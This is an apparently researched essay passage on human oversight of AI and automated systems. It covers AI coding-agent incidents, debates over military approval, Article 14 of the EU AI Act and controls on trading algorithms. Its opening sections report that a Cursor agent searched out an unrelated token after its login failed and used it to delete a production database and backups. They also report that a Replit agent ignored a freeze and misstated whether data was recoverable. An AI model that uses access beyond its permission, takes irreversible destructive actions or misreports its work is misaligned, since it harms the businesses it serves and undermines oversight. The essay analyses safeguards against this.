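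A similar deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that the deletion took 9 seconds.

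The agent had been working on a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed. It searched for other credentials and found a token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file. According to a blog post on Bubbles, someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage. Railway kept the backups in the same storage as the data and did not ask for confirmation before deleting it.

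Railway's response supports the main part of Crane's account. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway said it had recovered the data and fixed the part of its system that the agent had used. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

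The agent's written explanation of its behaviour is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match the real cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. Reviewers need independent records, especially since Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be restored.

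Requiring a person's approval could have prevented both deletions, but only if that person understood the request. Crane's company reportedly hadn't realised that the token could delete storage. A tired programmer who thought the agent was repairing a test system might easily have approved the deletion.

Watching the agent would have helped only if someone had noticed its search for a token. The nine seconds seem to cover only the deletion, so there may have been more time before that, but nobody has published how much.

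A waiting period would probably have saved the PocketOS data even if nobody had read a notice. If Railway had taken the database offline immediately but kept the data for two days, customers' complaints would have alerted Crane in time to reverse the deletion. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says Railway has since added a delay, though other accounts mention only a fix.

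Limits fixed in advance would have been the best protection. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. Replit announced afterwards that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

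Reviews of both cases found weaknesses that the companies could fix, but a fix at Replit did not protect a customer of Cursor and Railway nine months later.

### The dispute over human checks

Some military writers doubt that people can usefully approve decisions in a fast battle. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, challenge the popular assumption that people and AI together will outperform either alone. They argue that decisions will pile up waiting for the person, the slowest part of the system, and each delay will leave later decisions more out of date.

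They expect officers to clear the backlog in ways that undermine the system. An officer might approve many recommendations in a batch, accept them without checking, or change the software's settings so that fewer reach her. The armed forces could still claim to have a human in the loop. The essay's title comes from an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two workers hide chocolates in their clothes because they can't wrap them fast enough. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and speeds up the conveyor belt.

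Hill and Gerras support this with accounts of Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. One user said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". Another said that 36,000 more targets were waiting, which would take 200 hours to check at 20 seconds each. These accounts are good evidence that a long queue can turn approval into a formality, but weaker evidence that war leaves no time for careful checks. A list of targets doesn't require an immediate response as an incoming missile does, and commanders could have approved fewer strikes.

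Critics of nominal checks worry more about false reassurance. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argues that giving a person no job except approving a machine's actions is a design failure. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with a poorly explained error, and operators had to press P to continue. They became so used to pressing it that one restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The machine caused six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

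A nominal check can also hide who is responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. People can also shift responsibility onto the machine. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, cites a chess tournament organiser who said "We have nothing to do with the robot" after a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger.

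The two sides agree that hurried approval achieves little. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, but their argument doesn't apply where a commander has time to slow down. People can still be held responsible when no one has to give approval. If a captain switches a ship's gun to automatic, investigators can examine that decision, provided the records include who chose the setting and what he knew. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows for this.

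### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

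These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review (2026), the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

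Article 14 also says overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this between companies that provide systems and those that use them. Awareness may not be enough. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues trained some participants to recognise automation bias. The trained participants followed wrong advice less often than the others but missed as many problems that the aid failed to report. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. The two people required by Article 14 might do better because they must check separately.

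Article 14 sets no response times. This is reasonable for a hiring or lending system, where a decision can usually wait a day, but on a faster system a person may press the stop button too late. The law requires oversight to suit a system's risks, autonomy and use, and it lets providers build safeguards into the system. A provider could therefore reasonably combine automatic limits with human supervision.

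Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't cover most of the fastest systems. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and a coding agent working on car-rental software would probably not count as high-risk. AI trading programs aren't currently on the high-risk list either, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators. The list is open to review every year.

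### European rules for trading programs

Rules for trading programs deal with speed more directly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires both the trader in charge of a program and an independent risk-control team to monitor it in real time. The monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and firms must also have a kill switch.

Five seconds is quick enough for a person watching a large sale that lasts for hours, but it would have been slow at Knight, whose program lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds. If staff had received an alert after five seconds and taken another minute to stop the program, the firm would still have lost about $11 million at that rate.

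The regulation therefore also requires automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off until a designated employee turns it on again. The employee decides when to restart it and can wait until she understands what went wrong.

ESMA's non-binding briefing explains how national regulators should apply these duties. It calls for "hard blocks" that traders cannot lift themselves or avoid by splitting a large order into small ones. It also recommends "soft blocks", warnings that a trader can dismiss only by taking an action, such as entering the order again. ESMA reviewed these controls after Citigroup's mistyped order briefly crashed Nordic share prices in May 2022.

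If a program splits an order into smaller ones, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total of the smaller orders against the original. This check would catch a fault like the one at Knight.

ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a program chooses an order's price, quantity or timing, even if a person approves each order, so firms can't escape the rules by adding this approval. If a firm wants to send an order that its own limits have blocked, its risk-management team must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. The order can't reach the market during these checks, and such cases should be rare enough for the team and the authoriser to examine each order properly.
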